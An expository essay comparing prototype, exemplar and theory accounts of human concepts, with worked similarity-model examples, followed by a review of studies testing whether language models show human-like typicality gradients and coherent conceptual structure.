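# Do language model concepts behave like prototypes, exemplars or theories?

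## Three accounts of human concepts

A category is a set of things grouped together, such as birds, chairs or lies. A concept is whatever a mind uses to sort things into that set. The concept of a bird, for example, lets someone recognize an unfamiliar animal as a bird. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s over what a concept contains, and three answers have lasted. A concept may be a summary of what members are usually like, called a prototype. It may be a store of remembered members, called exemplars. Or it may be a small theory, a set of beliefs about what makes something the kind of thing it is.

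The same question now comes up for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learned from large amounts of text, and they apply words like "harmful" and "deceptive" to new cases. How far we can trust them with cases unlike those in the text depends partly on how they decide what a word applies to. All three answers, and the tests that distinguish them, come from experiments on people, many of them American undergraduates.

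### Definitions and what went wrong with them

What philosophers call the classical theory is older than these three accounts. It holds that a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The stock example is *bachelor*, defined as an unmarried man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, Socrates already assumed this when he asked what all pious things share and tested each proposed definition against counterexamples.

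The theory is appealing because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lays out, one list of conditions explains how people learn a concept (they assemble the conditions), how they sort things (they check the conditions) and what the word refers to (whatever meets the conditions). Some concepts do work this way. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, recalls sitting on a London jury whose judge defined the crime of receiving stolen goods. The jury should convict if it was sure that the accused had the property, that somebody had stolen it earlier, and that the accused knew it was stolen. People can also discover rules like this for themselves. In the 1950s Jerome Bruner and his collaborators showed students an array of 81 figures, told them that one figure belonged to a class, and let them ask about others until they had found the rule. Rules of the form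 "this feature and that feature" tended to be the easiest to find.

Outside law and mathematics, attempts to define concepts have a poor record. Philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and no replacement has won general agreement. Psychologists objected that people treat a robin as a better example of a *bird* than a penguin, even though neither should be more of a bird than the other if both satisfy the definition.

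Eleanor Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, measured how consistently people judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. She gave 209 students the names of 50 to 60 members of each of ten everyday categories, such as fruit, bird, vehicle and weapon, and asked them to rate each one from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor example or not a member at all). She told them in the instructions that "some reds are redder than others" and that they shouldn't worry about why. The students agreed closely. When Rosch split them into random halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at .97 or higher, and in nine of the ten categories 95 percent of the students gave the top-ranked item a 1. This ordering from better to worse members is called the typicality gradient. It also appears in response times, since people confirm that an apple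 is a fruit faster than they confirm that a plum is.

Category boundaries are also fuzzy. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked thirty students 540 yes-or-no questions about whether an item belonged to a category, then brought them back to answer the same questions again. Everyone agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but on bookends the students disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers. *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, a blog post that quotes Murphy's textbook on the experiment, reports that students reversed themselves on 22 percent of the in-between items but on fewer than 3 percent of the best examples and clear nonmembers, so the reversals don't come from carelessness. Verheyen, White and Égré, in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, repeated the two-session design with sixty students and 132 pairs and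 again found frequent reversals.

None of this contradicts the classical theory outright, since someone might have a definition of furniture and be unsure whether bookends meet it. But the theory gives no reason to expect a gradient, or to expect uncertainty to be greatest for items with intermediate typicality ratings.

### Prototypes

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tried to explain the gradient with an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He had suggested that the things under one word may resemble each other as members of a family do, through overlapping likenesses, with no feature common to them all. Rosch and Mervis took twenty members from each of six categories and gave students a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes. Four of the categories had just one attribute that held for all twenty members, and the other two had none. Even the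 shared attributes were often useless as definitions, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread.

Rosch and Mervis then weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, and calculated an item's family resemblance by adding up the weights of its attributes. These scores tracked the typicality ratings closely, with rank correlations between 0.84 for vegetables and 0.94 for weapons. Typical members are the ones that have most in common with the rest. The attribute counts also suggest why people feel so sure that a definition must exist. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the figures were 16 and zero. People who think of oranges and apples when they hear "fruit" will notice many common features, and may assume that all fruit share them.

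On the prototype account, a person stores a summary of this structure, usually described as a list of weighted features. For *weapon*, "can do harm" has a high weight and "made of metal" a low one. To classify a new object, a person adds up the weights of the features it has, subtracts for mismatches, and accepts it if the total passes some threshold. An animal that eats meat, wears a collar and lives as a pet gets a few points toward *dog*, but without the bark or the shape of the head it falls short. Gregory Murphy (2002), in the textbook chapter *Theories*, points out that few psychologists have adopted the view that the summary is one ideal example, and that Rosch denied holding it. One ideal bird could not represent penguins, hummingbirds and turkeys, and a single best example would carry no information about how much members vary (dogs vary far more than cats).

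This account explains all the awkward findings. No particular feature has to be present, so the search for definitions was bound to fail. Typical items collect points quickly, so people answer faster about them. Bookends score near the threshold, where a slight change in which features come to mind is enough to change the answer.

The experiment most closely tied to the prototype account used dot patterns instead of words. In a 1968 study that Hampton describes, Michael Posner and Steven Keele scattered nine dots at random on a plain background to make prototype A, then did the same again to make prototype B. They moved the dots to produce distorted versions of each, and people learned to sort these into the two families. In a later test, people easily classified the two original patterns, even when they had never seen them during training. This result can be explained without assuming that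 learners extracted the average of what they saw, though it looks like good evidence that they did.

### Exemplars

Smith and Medin (1981) listed as the first assumption of the classical view that a concept is a single description of a whole class. The prototype account kept that assumption but dropped the necessary conditions. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer's 1978 exemplar account dropped the assumption too. On this account, as Murphy puts it, your concept of dogs is the set of dogs you remember, with no summary of them. When you see a new animal, you recall animals in proportion to their similarity to it and use their labels to classify it.

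Both accounts have simple mathematical forms, and putting them next to each other shows how close they are. Treat each item as a point, so that any two items x and y lie some distance d apart. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance:

s(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y))

Identical items have similarity 1. Items one unit apart have similarity 0.37, and at five units it is down to 0.007. A prototype model compares the new item with the average of each category:

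P(A given x) = s(x, average of A) / [s(x, average of A) + s(x, average of B)]

The standard exemplar model is the generalized context model, or GCM, which Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s from Medin and Schaffer's work. It sums the similarity of the new item to every stored member:

P(A given x) = Σ s(x, a) / [Σ s(x, a) + Σ s(x, b)]

Here a runs over all stored members of A and b over all stored members of B.

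Suppose that items differ only in size. Category A has two members, at 0 and 10, category B has one member, at 4, and a new item is at 5. The prototype model compares the new item with the average of each category. The average of A is 5, so the similarity is 1. The average of B is 4, so the similarity is 0.37. The model therefore gives A a probability of 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The GCM compares the new item with each member. The members of A are each five units away, with a similarity of about 0.007, for a total of about 0.013. The member of B is one unit away, with a similarity of 0.37. The probability of A is therefore about 0.04. The two models use the same three training items and the same similarity function, but they favor different categories because the average of A lies in a gap where A has no members.

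The full GCM has adjustable weights for how much attention each dimension gets, and an adjustable sensitivity c, which turns the similarity function into exp(−c·d). The example above uses c = 1. With c at 0.1, similarity fades more slowly with distance and the two models nearly agree, with the probability of A at 0.57 under the GCM and 0.52 under the prototype model. A researcher who sets c to whatever fits the data best has a fair amount of freedom, so a good fit by itself is weaker evidence than it looks.

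In the better tests, prototype and exemplar models predict opposite orders of difficulty. The most famous design, known as the 5–4 structure, uses figures with four features that each take one of two values, written as 1 or 0. Category A has five members (1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111) and category B has four (1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000). Members of A mostly have 1s, so 1110 is more typical of A than 1010 and, under a prototype model, should be easier to classify. With the number of mismatched features as the distance and c set to 1, the prototype formula gives a 0.70 probability of classifying 1110 as A and 0.66 for 1010. The GCM reverses the order, giving 0.69 for 1110 and 0.80 for 1010, because 1010 is one feature away from two members of A and no member of B, while 1110 is one feature away from one member of A and two members of B. In Medin and Schaffer's experiments, people made fewer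 mistakes on 1010, as the GCM predicts.

*Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) reviews the studies that followed, in which exemplar models repeatedly fitted people's answers better than prototype models did. Exemplar models also cope with exceptions, and they capture how much the members of a category vary, which a simple average does not record. For example, basketballs are all nearly the same size but watermelons are not, so an object midway between the two average sizes is probably a watermelon.

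But J. David Smith and John Paul Minda argued in 2000 that the 5–4 structure has little to do with everyday concepts like birds and furniture. More than thirty experiments had used the same nine training items, which have no clear family resemblance and are very hard to learn. In one study, only 36 of 96 participants managed a single error-free pass in 32 runs through the items. With nine confusing figures and hours of repetition, people can do little except memorize them. Zubek and Kuncheva add that these studies tested how well a model fitted answers already collected, not how well it predicted new ones, which favors flexible models. Another, older objection is that nobody could store every dog they have ever met and consult all those memories each time. This objection has some force for people, but less for a machine with billions of adjustable numbers.

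### Theories

Prototype and exemplar models both rely on similarity, and neither includes the reasons features go together. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that this leaves out the most important part of a concept. People know that birds have wings, fly and lay eggs, but they also have at least a rough idea of how these facts are connected, and they suppose that something inside birds is responsible for them. In the theory account, a concept includes such beliefs about causes, functions or hidden nature.

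In the signature experiment, Frank Keil told children about an animal that was born a skunk but came to look and behave like a cat. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children reliably answer that it is still a skunk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the parallel case of a dog that surgeons have altered to look like a raccoon. It adds that similarity predicts quick, unreflective judgments well, but that people set appearance aside when they stop to think.

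The prototype account can also give the right answer if we add "had skunk parents" and "has skunk insides" to the list of features and give them very large weights. But this assumes the weights without explaining why parentage, which nobody can see, should outweigh the fur, the smell and the stripe together. The theory account's explanation is that people take an animal's hidden nature to cause its observable features.

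Psychologists call this belief psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that a hidden property makes something a member of its kind and causes its visible features. Susan Gelman's *Psychological essentialism in children* (2004) reviewed evidence that the tendency appears early. Young children consider more than visible features when they learn words, extend what they know to new members of a category and reason about the insides of things. Gelman contrasted this with the older view that children's thinking is limited to surface features. A person can be sure that something makes a tiger a tiger without knowing what it is, and rely on biologists for the details.

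Essentialism doesn't extend to every grouping. In *Causal essentialism in kinds*, Ahn, Taylor and colleagues (2013) compared kinds with arbitrary groupings. They invented eight categories of animals, artifacts and disorders, each with three features, and wrote two introductions for each. Some participants read that there is a kind of animal called an egoogle. Others read that a high school student had searched the web for animals and named the ones on the even-numbered pages of results "egoogles". The three features were the same in both versions. Ahn and colleagues asked whether there was something that all and only egoogles share and that causes their other features, whether or not anyone knows what it is. On a scale from 1 to 8, the 31 Yale students averaged 5.77 for the kinds and 3.65 for the arbitrary groupings. The gap held for artifacts as well as living things and was largest for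 medical disorders.

A second experiment, with 96 people online, tested what participants would infer rather than what they would endorse. Participants read that the features of one particular egoogle form a causal chain: it eats weeds, this makes it smell bad, and the smell keeps predators away. They then rated how likely it was that other egoogles work the same way. The average rating was 8.07 out of 9 for kinds and 6.35 for arbitrary groupings.

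A model that computes similarity over the three listed features would give both versions the same answer, but people did not. This is among the clearest separations in the human literature, though it has limits. Michael Strevens had objected to earlier studies that people may believe only that *something* causes the features, without believing that it defines the kind. Ahn and colleagues responded by putting "all and only" into the question, but the question then asked about defining and causing at once, so it is somewhat unclear which part people were answering. When they dropped the silly criterion and compared people who share a known mental disorder with people who just happen to share three symptoms, the ratings were closer, at 4.98 and 3.83 on a 9-point scale, and nearer to undecided than convinced.

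The theory account has two deeper problems. First, if a concept gets its content from the theory around it, two people with different beliefs about dogs have different concepts of dog, and it is hard to explain how they can disagree about the same animal. Second, the account began as a verbal argument, without an equation like those of the two accounts above, which makes it harder to refute.

### Why a typicality gradient settles little

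The typicality gradient doesn't favor the prototype account over the exemplar account, because an exemplar model can produce it too. Take a category with stored members at 1, 2, 4 and 5, and let an item's typicality be its summed similarity to all four, without computing an average. The inner members, 2 and 4, score 1.55, and the outer members, 1 and 5, score 1.44. Of two items that nobody has stored, one at 3, the exact center, scores 1.01, and one at 6, just past the edge, scores 0.53. The center of the category therefore does well even though nobody has seen it, which was Posner and Keele's result. An exemplar model can produce what looks like a prototype because most members of most categories lie around the middle. The two models make different predictions only for categories with gaps, exceptions or clusters, like the one with members at 0 and 10.

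Rosch and Mervis offered family resemblance as a description of how categories are built. They said it was not a model of how the mind processes categories, but many later readers treated it as one.

*What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) added to this doubt by applying Rosch's procedures to categories that nobody disputes have definitions (odd number, even number, female, plane geometry figure), alongside sports, vehicles, fruits and vegetables. People rated some members of the defined categories as better examples than others, just as they did for the other categories, and were faster to confirm that the better examples belonged. In a third experiment, new participants said that being an odd number is not a matter of degree, but still gave the numbers graded ratings afterwards.

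If a typicality gradient appears even for a concept that people know to be all-or-nothing, then a gradient can't show that a concept lacks a definition. Armstrong and colleagues sketched a dual theory to explain this, in which a concept has a core that determines membership and a separate, quicker procedure for spotting likely members. Typicality would belong to the spotting procedure. Hampton (1998) also found differences between typicality and membership when he reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*. Typicality predicted yes-or-no membership very well across most items, but there were systematic exceptions. Looking like a member raised an item's typicality more than its membership, while having the right underlying nature raised its membership more than its typicality. How good an example something is and whether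 it is a member are different questions, and researchers who ask only one can easily mistake its answer for an answer to the other.

What does separate the accounts is their behavior in unusual cases. The table assumes that the similarity in question is similarity of visible features.

| Test | Prototype account | Exemplar account | Theory account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item near a category's average but far from all its members | In | Out | Depends on what produced its features |
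| Odd item that closely matches one odd stored member | Out | In | Depends on what produced its features |
| Removing one case from a large training set | Hardly any effect | Changes the verdict on items close to that case | No effect, unless the case was evidence about causes |
| New appearance, same origin and insides | Verdict follows the appearance | Verdict follows the appearance | Verdict stays the same |
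| Same features, different story about why they go together | No change | No change | Verdict or inferences change |

### Ends of a line, and mixtures

Prototype and exemplar models are more alike than decades of argument suggest. Zubek and Kuncheva observe that they differ technically only in the number of points that represent a category. A prototype model uses one point per category, while an exemplar model uses one for each remembered member. Models in between use a handful of points, such as one for small dogs, one for large dogs and one for hairless dogs. Machine learning has many algorithms for choosing these points. "Condensing" methods keep the cases that the current set gets wrong, so they tend to end up with exceptions near the category boundary. "Editing" methods delete cases whose neighbors carry a different label and keep those well inside the boundary.

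Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024), in *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, set out the same idea in terms of probability. By Bayes' rule, the chance that item x belongs to category c is proportional to p(x given c), how often c produces items like x, multiplied by p(c), how common c is. Learning a category then means estimating the curve p(x given c). A prototype model assumes a fixed shape for the curve, such as a bell, and learns where to center it. An exemplar model puts a small bump on every remembered case and adds up the bumps. Because the GCM sums rather than averages, it favors categories with more stored members, much as Bayes' rule favors common categories. Mixture models use a moderate number of bumps and fall between the two. Prototype and exemplar models therefore differ in how much detail the learner keeps, and the sensible amount depends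 on how complicated the category is and how much the learner has seen.

Theories don't fall on the line between prototypes and exemplars, because changing the number of stored points never turns a similarity model into a belief about causes. The choice between similarity and theory is therefore separate from the choice between prototypes and exemplars, and larger.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the debate as having given way to acceptance that prototypes, exemplars and theories all play a part, with the same person drawing on different ones on different occasions. People also differ in how they approach a new set of examples. Hampton reports that some look for a rule, some memorize cases, and some learn nothing at all. Psychologists still disagree about how to describe this mixture. Some hold that a single concept has several kinds of structure, with the prototype used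 for fast sorting and the theory for considered judgment. Others hold that each structure is a separate concept. Edouard Machery has argued that the structures have so little in common that psychology should drop the word "concept". Anyone studying a machine therefore has reason to consider from the start that it may use all three, depending on the task, and that a test of quick sorting and a test of careful judgment may give different answers about the same system.

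### Four ways to examine a language model

A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that come next in the training text get higher probabilities. Developers usually then train the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Any concept of *bird* the model has comes from how people use words, since nobody writes one into it. In particular, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, it comes from which words tend to appear near each other.

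The easiest thing to study is what the model writes. A researcher can put Rosch's rating instructions or Keil's skunk story in the prompt, the text that the model continues, and read the answer. The researcher can also describe an invented category in the prompt, give a few labeled examples, and see how the model sorts new ones. Learning from the prompt is called in-context learning and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, while in-weights learning is the change that training makes to them. Written answers are hard to interpret because the training text contains a lot of psychology. A model that ranks robins above penguins as examples of birds may be reproducing a well-known result about people.

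Word probabilities avoid some of these problems because researchers can measure them without asking the model to rate typicality. They can compare the probability of "bird" after "A robin is a" with its probability after "A penguin is a". Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence. The nearest human measure is the time people take to confirm such sentences. But common words raise a sentence's probability whether or not the things they name are typical.

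Researchers can also look inside the model. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list, called a hidden state, that takes in more of the surrounding text. Each list is a point in a space, so the distances and averages discussed above apply directly. The average position of a category's members is its centroid, and a researcher can check whether typical members lie closer to it. Rosch and Mervis did something similar with people. They asked fifteen students how similar each pair of items was, had a computer turn the answers into a map, and found the items with the most family resemblance near the middle. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, tests whether a property such as "this sentence is false" can be read off from them. A successful probe does not show that the model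 uses the property, which is harder to establish.

The last source of evidence, the training data, has no real counterpart in psychology. Nobody can list every dog a person has met, which is one reason psychologists argued over exemplars for so long using nine-item laboratory categories. When developers publish a model's training text, researchers can search it for the cases closest to a new one. They can also train a small model from scratch on categories they design, choosing exactly which examples it sees, then remove an example and train it again.

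## Typicality in what models say

A model's concepts are easiest to study through its output, and most of the research starts there, with the typicality gradient. A gradient doesn't show whether a model uses prototypes or exemplars, because both produce one. We still want to know whether language models have a gradient and whether it ranks examples in the same order as ours. If a model treated penguins as better examples of birds than robins, we would have little reason to expect it to use the word "bird" as we do.

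### Sentence probabilities in early models

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, took the 565 items that Rosch's students had rated for typicality in ten categories and turned each into a sentence such as "A robin is a bird." They gave a model everything up to the last word and recorded the probability it assigned to the category name. If the model's sense of typicality resembles people's, that probability should be higher for items that people rated as more typical.

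The models were GPT, GPT-2, BERT and several relatives, all released between 2018 and 2020. Their rank correlations with the students' ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Every model gave higher probabilities to the typical half of the items than to the atypical half, but the difference was smaller than in the human ratings. Larger models generally did better. For comparison, Misra and colleagues built a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it using counts from English Wikipedia. It came last, but not far behind four of the smaller neural models, so counting short strings of words was enough to reproduce a good part of the typicality gradient.

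Their second test came from a 1990 experiment by Daniel Osherson and colleagues. People who learn that robins have an unfamiliar property are fairly willing to conclude that all birds have it, and less willing if they learn it about penguins. Misra and colleagues gave each model a sentence like "Robins can dax" and measured the probability of "All birds can dax" as the next sentence. They used a made-up word so that the training data would contain no information about the property. They did this for 12,180 pairs of sentences.

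A model may make the second sentence probable just because it repeats "can dax". To control for this, Misra and colleagues also measured the probability of conclusions about the wrong category, such as fruits, and of the right conclusion after a scrambled first sentence. These two measurements accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the original scores. After they removed this influence, the scores still correlated with typicality at between 0.27 and 0.45, and model size made almost no difference.

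Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) concluded that text alone is not enough to learn typicality as people do. That was a reasonable conclusion about models from 2020, but it fits later models poorly.

### Asking for a rating

A researcher can ask a chat model directly how typical an item is of its category. In *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, Heyman and Heyman (2023) gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, lists of category members and the rating scales that human participants had used. They compared its answers with two published sets of average human ratings, a Dutch set covering 15 categories and an English set covering 11. The average correlation was 0.58 with the Dutch ratings, and 0.64 and 0.60 with those of younger and older English speakers.

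The correlations behind these averages vary widely by category. On the Dutch norms, the correlation was 0.92 for musical instruments and 0.19 for birds. ChatGPT agreed with the group's average better than any of the 28 human raters on instruments, but worse than all 28 on birds. When Heyman and Heyman collected ChatGPT's ratings again a few days later, they correlated with the first set at about 0.85, which is roughly how well people agree with their own ratings after a day.

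Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, tested passages of text rather than single words. They showed GPT-4 a book description, asked 20 times how typical the book was of the mystery genre on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged the scores. They used 1,000 descriptions, half of them of mysteries, with about ten human ratings each, and a similar set for romance. They used the same method to rate how typical each of 900 tweets by members of the US Congress was of the Democratic or the Republican Party.

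The baseline was an earlier method, a version of BERT with extra training on 680,000 labeled book descriptions or a million tweets. GPT-4 got no extra training for the task. The table gives correlations with the average human rating. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-3 figures come from the June 2023 working paper by Le Mens and colleagues. "Members only" means only items that belong to the category, such as mysteries for the mystery genre or tweets by Democrats for the Democratic Party.

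| Concept | GPT-4, all texts | GPT-4, members only | Trained BERT, all texts | GPT-3.5, all texts | GPT-3, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.06 |
| Romance | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.87 | −0.27 |
| Democratic Party | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Republican Party | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

A model that could only tell mysteries from other books would already get a high correlation in the first column, because half the texts in each set don't belong to the category. The second column is closer to what Rosch measured, because it compares members with other members. Its correlations are lower, partly because any correlation shrinks when the range of scores narrows, but they still show that GPT-4's scores track differences between one mystery and another. People also disagree about these texts, and GPT-4's score predicted one person's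 rating better than another person's rating did.

### Other languages and narrower categories

Nearly all of this work used English prompts. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (2025), Gupta, Haarer and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini in five languages on eight categories, including animals, fruits, sports and professions. The prompt, translated into each language, told the model to answer as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country and to rate each item from 1 to 10. They averaged ten ratings per item. Their human data came from naming tasks, in which people list members of a category. The more people list an item, the more typical it counts as.

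The correlation with speakers of the same language, averaged over the eight categories, was 0.74 for French, 0.69 for English, 0.46 for German, 0.44 for Spanish and 0.17 for Portuguese. The amount of training text doesn't explain this order. By one outside estimate, English makes up 28 percent of the training data, while French makes up 2.9 percent and Spanish about the same. Differences in the human data may explain more of the order. The Portuguese norms came from children, some as young as three, and the German ones from 20 people with no time limit.

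When Gupta and colleagues prompted the model in German or Spanish, its ratings correlated more strongly with the American norms (above 0.58) than with the German or Spanish norms. The model may apply a largely American typicality gradient whatever language it answers in, or the American norms, which came from 246 adults, may just be better data. The cross-language figures are also based on few items, often about ten per category and sometimes six, because they include only items that appear in all five sets of norms.

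In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) studied narrower categories, such as kinds of dog rather than kinds of animal. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses, and scored each answer by how many people gave it and how early. Eight open models then did the same task. Nemo-12B matched people best, but only 24 percent of its top five answers were also in the human top five. Some model answers named things that don't exist. Llama-3.1-70B listed a "red California fir", apparently by recombining the names of real trees.

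To test typicality, they used sentence probabilities again. They put the top and bottom human answers for each concept into the sentence "X is a type of Y" and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the sentence with the top answer. Guessing would be right half the time. Llama-3.1-70B was right for 59 percent of the concepts where the gap between the top and bottom answers was small, and for 70 percent where it was large. The average over all eight models rose from 47 percent for small gaps to 61 percent for large ones.

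Each of these groups held only about 55 concepts, so one model's improvement could be chance. All eight models improved, but they were tested on the same concepts, so these were not eight independent tests. The pattern still makes sense, because if Italians mention two kinds of glass almost equally often, there is hardly any human preference for a model to match.

### Newer models

The newest model in the rating studies above is GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave the naming task to 105 models released over five years, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. There were 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", and each model answered most of them eight times. Oak made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, hammer 95 percent for tools and carrot 92 percent for vegetables.

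People's answers vary much more than models' do. In American norms from around 2004, 31 percent of people named oak first. Across the 20 categories that Parikh could compare with these norms, the most common answer made up on average 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of people's. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. Models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. Orange was the first fruit named by 14 percent of people, but it came up three times in 828 model answers. Asking for something less typical did not add much variety. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44 percent of the answers were durian.

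The early models had a flatter gradient than people, while the models in Parikh's census favor the top item about twice as heavily as people do. But the two results come from different measurements. Someone who says "oak" every time might still rate maple almost as highly, and one-word answers wouldn't show that.

Parikh also looked at when in training the preference arises, using open models whose developers had released intermediate versions. Before any conversational training, these models ranked the field's favorite answer first among about six leading candidates in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. In the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B, the first stage of conversational training left that share at 68 percent but shifted more probability onto the favorite. The preference seems to come mostly from the original training text, and later training strengthens it.

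### A rating and a probability are different measurements

To rate how typical a penguin is as a bird, a model needs some ordering of birds and must be able to report it when asked. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, separated these two abilities. Given the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. Or they can quote the fragment in a prompt, ask which word is likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of the same two words as the answer. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same result both ways.

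Hu and Levy tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families and found that asking a model a question did not always give the same result as measuring its word probabilities directly. Direct measurement was generally at least as accurate, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer such a question does not prove that it lacks the knowledge. The same caution applies to the last column of the table above. The GPT-3 model gave a score of 50 to more than 90 percent of the tweets, which looks more like an inability to use the scale than a judgment that all tweets are equally typical. Le Mens and colleagues report excellent results from a GPT-3 model after extra training, though the training may have taught it the distinctions as well as the scale.

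Accurate typicality ratings don't show that a model uses typicality to categorize. It could rate birds accurately by drawing on what people have written about typical birds, and use none of that when classifying something as a bird. Sentence probabilities are closer to ordinary use, but they are affected by anything that affects the next word. After "A penguin is a", for example, the word "flightless" takes some of the probability that would otherwise go to "bird", but this doesn't make a penguin less of a bird. Writers also tend to leave out what everyone knows, so text is a distorted record of what is typical.

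The two methods sometimes agree. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) used next-word probabilities to score how strongly open models connect categories with features, such as airplanes with being fast. A second model judged whether each feature could be inferred from text that the first model wrote freely, and the scores correlated with these judgments at 0.88. For simple associations like these, the choice of method may not matter much.

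### How a gradient could arise without a graded concept

Suppose a model gives "robin" a probability of 1 in 10,000 after "A", and "cassowary" 1 in a million. Suppose it also gives "bird" a probability of 0.2 after "A robin is a" and 0.4 after "A cassowary is a". If we ignore the probabilities of the words "is a", the robin sentence is 50 times as probable as the cassowary sentence, even though "bird" is twice as probable in the cassowary sentence. A researcher who scored whole sentences would see a typicality gradient that came entirely from word frequency.

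Misra and colleagues avoided this by scoring only the category name, given the item. Pedrotti and colleagues scored the whole sentence, including the item's name, so their models may have succeeded partly because people often mention familiar things first. But frequency did not explain everything the models generated. Five of them had bulldog among their top five dogs, although chihuahua is more common in Italian text.

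Parikh tested the frequency explanation on the answers of all 105 models, and it did poorly. The most common answer was also the answer with the highest word frequency in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers were "potato". If models picked answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would make up about 12 percent of a category's answers on average, but it made up 63 percent. Frequency had some effect, since more common words tended to be given more often within a category, with an average rank correlation of 0.30.

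A count of single words can't rule out a subtler version of the objection, that "carrot" may go with "vegetable" more closely than "potato" does. Mun and colleagues found something like this for features. They measured how much more often a category and a feature appear in the same document than their separate frequencies would predict. Higher values went with stronger associations in larger models but not in smaller ones. If writers use the word "bird" more around robins than around emus, a model that had learned only this would reproduce much of the human gradient without a summary of birds or any comparison between them.

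Contamination is also a concern, because psychologists have published typicality norms since the 1970s and a model may have seen them during training. Gupta and colleagues raise this concern about GPT-4o-mini, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed. Their prompt also explained typicality to the model, using a robin and a penguin as an example.

Simple copying can't account for all the results. Members of Congress posted the tweets in the GPT-4 study between January and May 2023, and the model's original training data ended in September 2021. Pedrotti and colleagues collected their Italian answers in 2023 and had not released them when they tested their models. ChatGPT's poor showing on birds points the same way, since birds are the textbook example and a model reciting psychology should do well on them. (This last point is weak, because textbooks mention a handful of birds and the norms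 list dozens.)

The tweets are the best of this evidence. Nobody had rated them before, so GPT-4 had to apply something it had learned about the parties to new text, and its scores followed human judgments even among tweets from the same party. But those scores could have come from a summary of typical Republican positions, a large store of remembered Republican statements, or many loose associations between words and parties. They could even have come from a definition, if they reflected how clearly each tweet met it. People rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though "odd number" has a strict definition. Ratings and sentence probabilities can show that a model's behavior is graded and how closely it matches ours, but not which of these mechanisms produced it.

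### The same concepts across three tasks

Researchers can learn more from behavior by checking whether different tasks reveal the same structure. If a person draws on one concept of a lizard whenever they talk about lizards, their answers should show a similar structure in each task. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, using 30 concepts, half tools and half reptiles and amphibians. The tasks were listing features, choosing which of two things is more similar to a third, and rating the similarity of two things from 1 to 7. They calculated the distances between the concepts from each task, then measured how much of the variation in one set of distances could be explained by another.

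For people, the feature lists and the three-way choices shared 96 percent of the variation, the lists and the similarity ratings 84 percent, and the choices and the ratings 72 percent. This agreement is striking because the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other two sets from Americans, years apart. For GPT-3, the similarity ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either of the other two tasks.

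Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a conceptual core that stays stable across tasks, and that a language model may lack one because its representation of a word depends on the surrounding text. Their results also allow a narrower reading, that GPT-3 was inconsistent mainly in its ratings. Its feature lists and three-way choices shared 72 percent of their variation, which equals the lowest human figure, and both matched the human results fairly well. Hu and Levy's work gives a reason to expect the ratings to differ, since a model may have an orderly set of similarities and still be bad at putting a number on them. When Suresh and colleagues had some models reason step by step before answering, the answers moved closer to the human ones, but consistency between tasks improved in only some of those models and stayed well below the human level.

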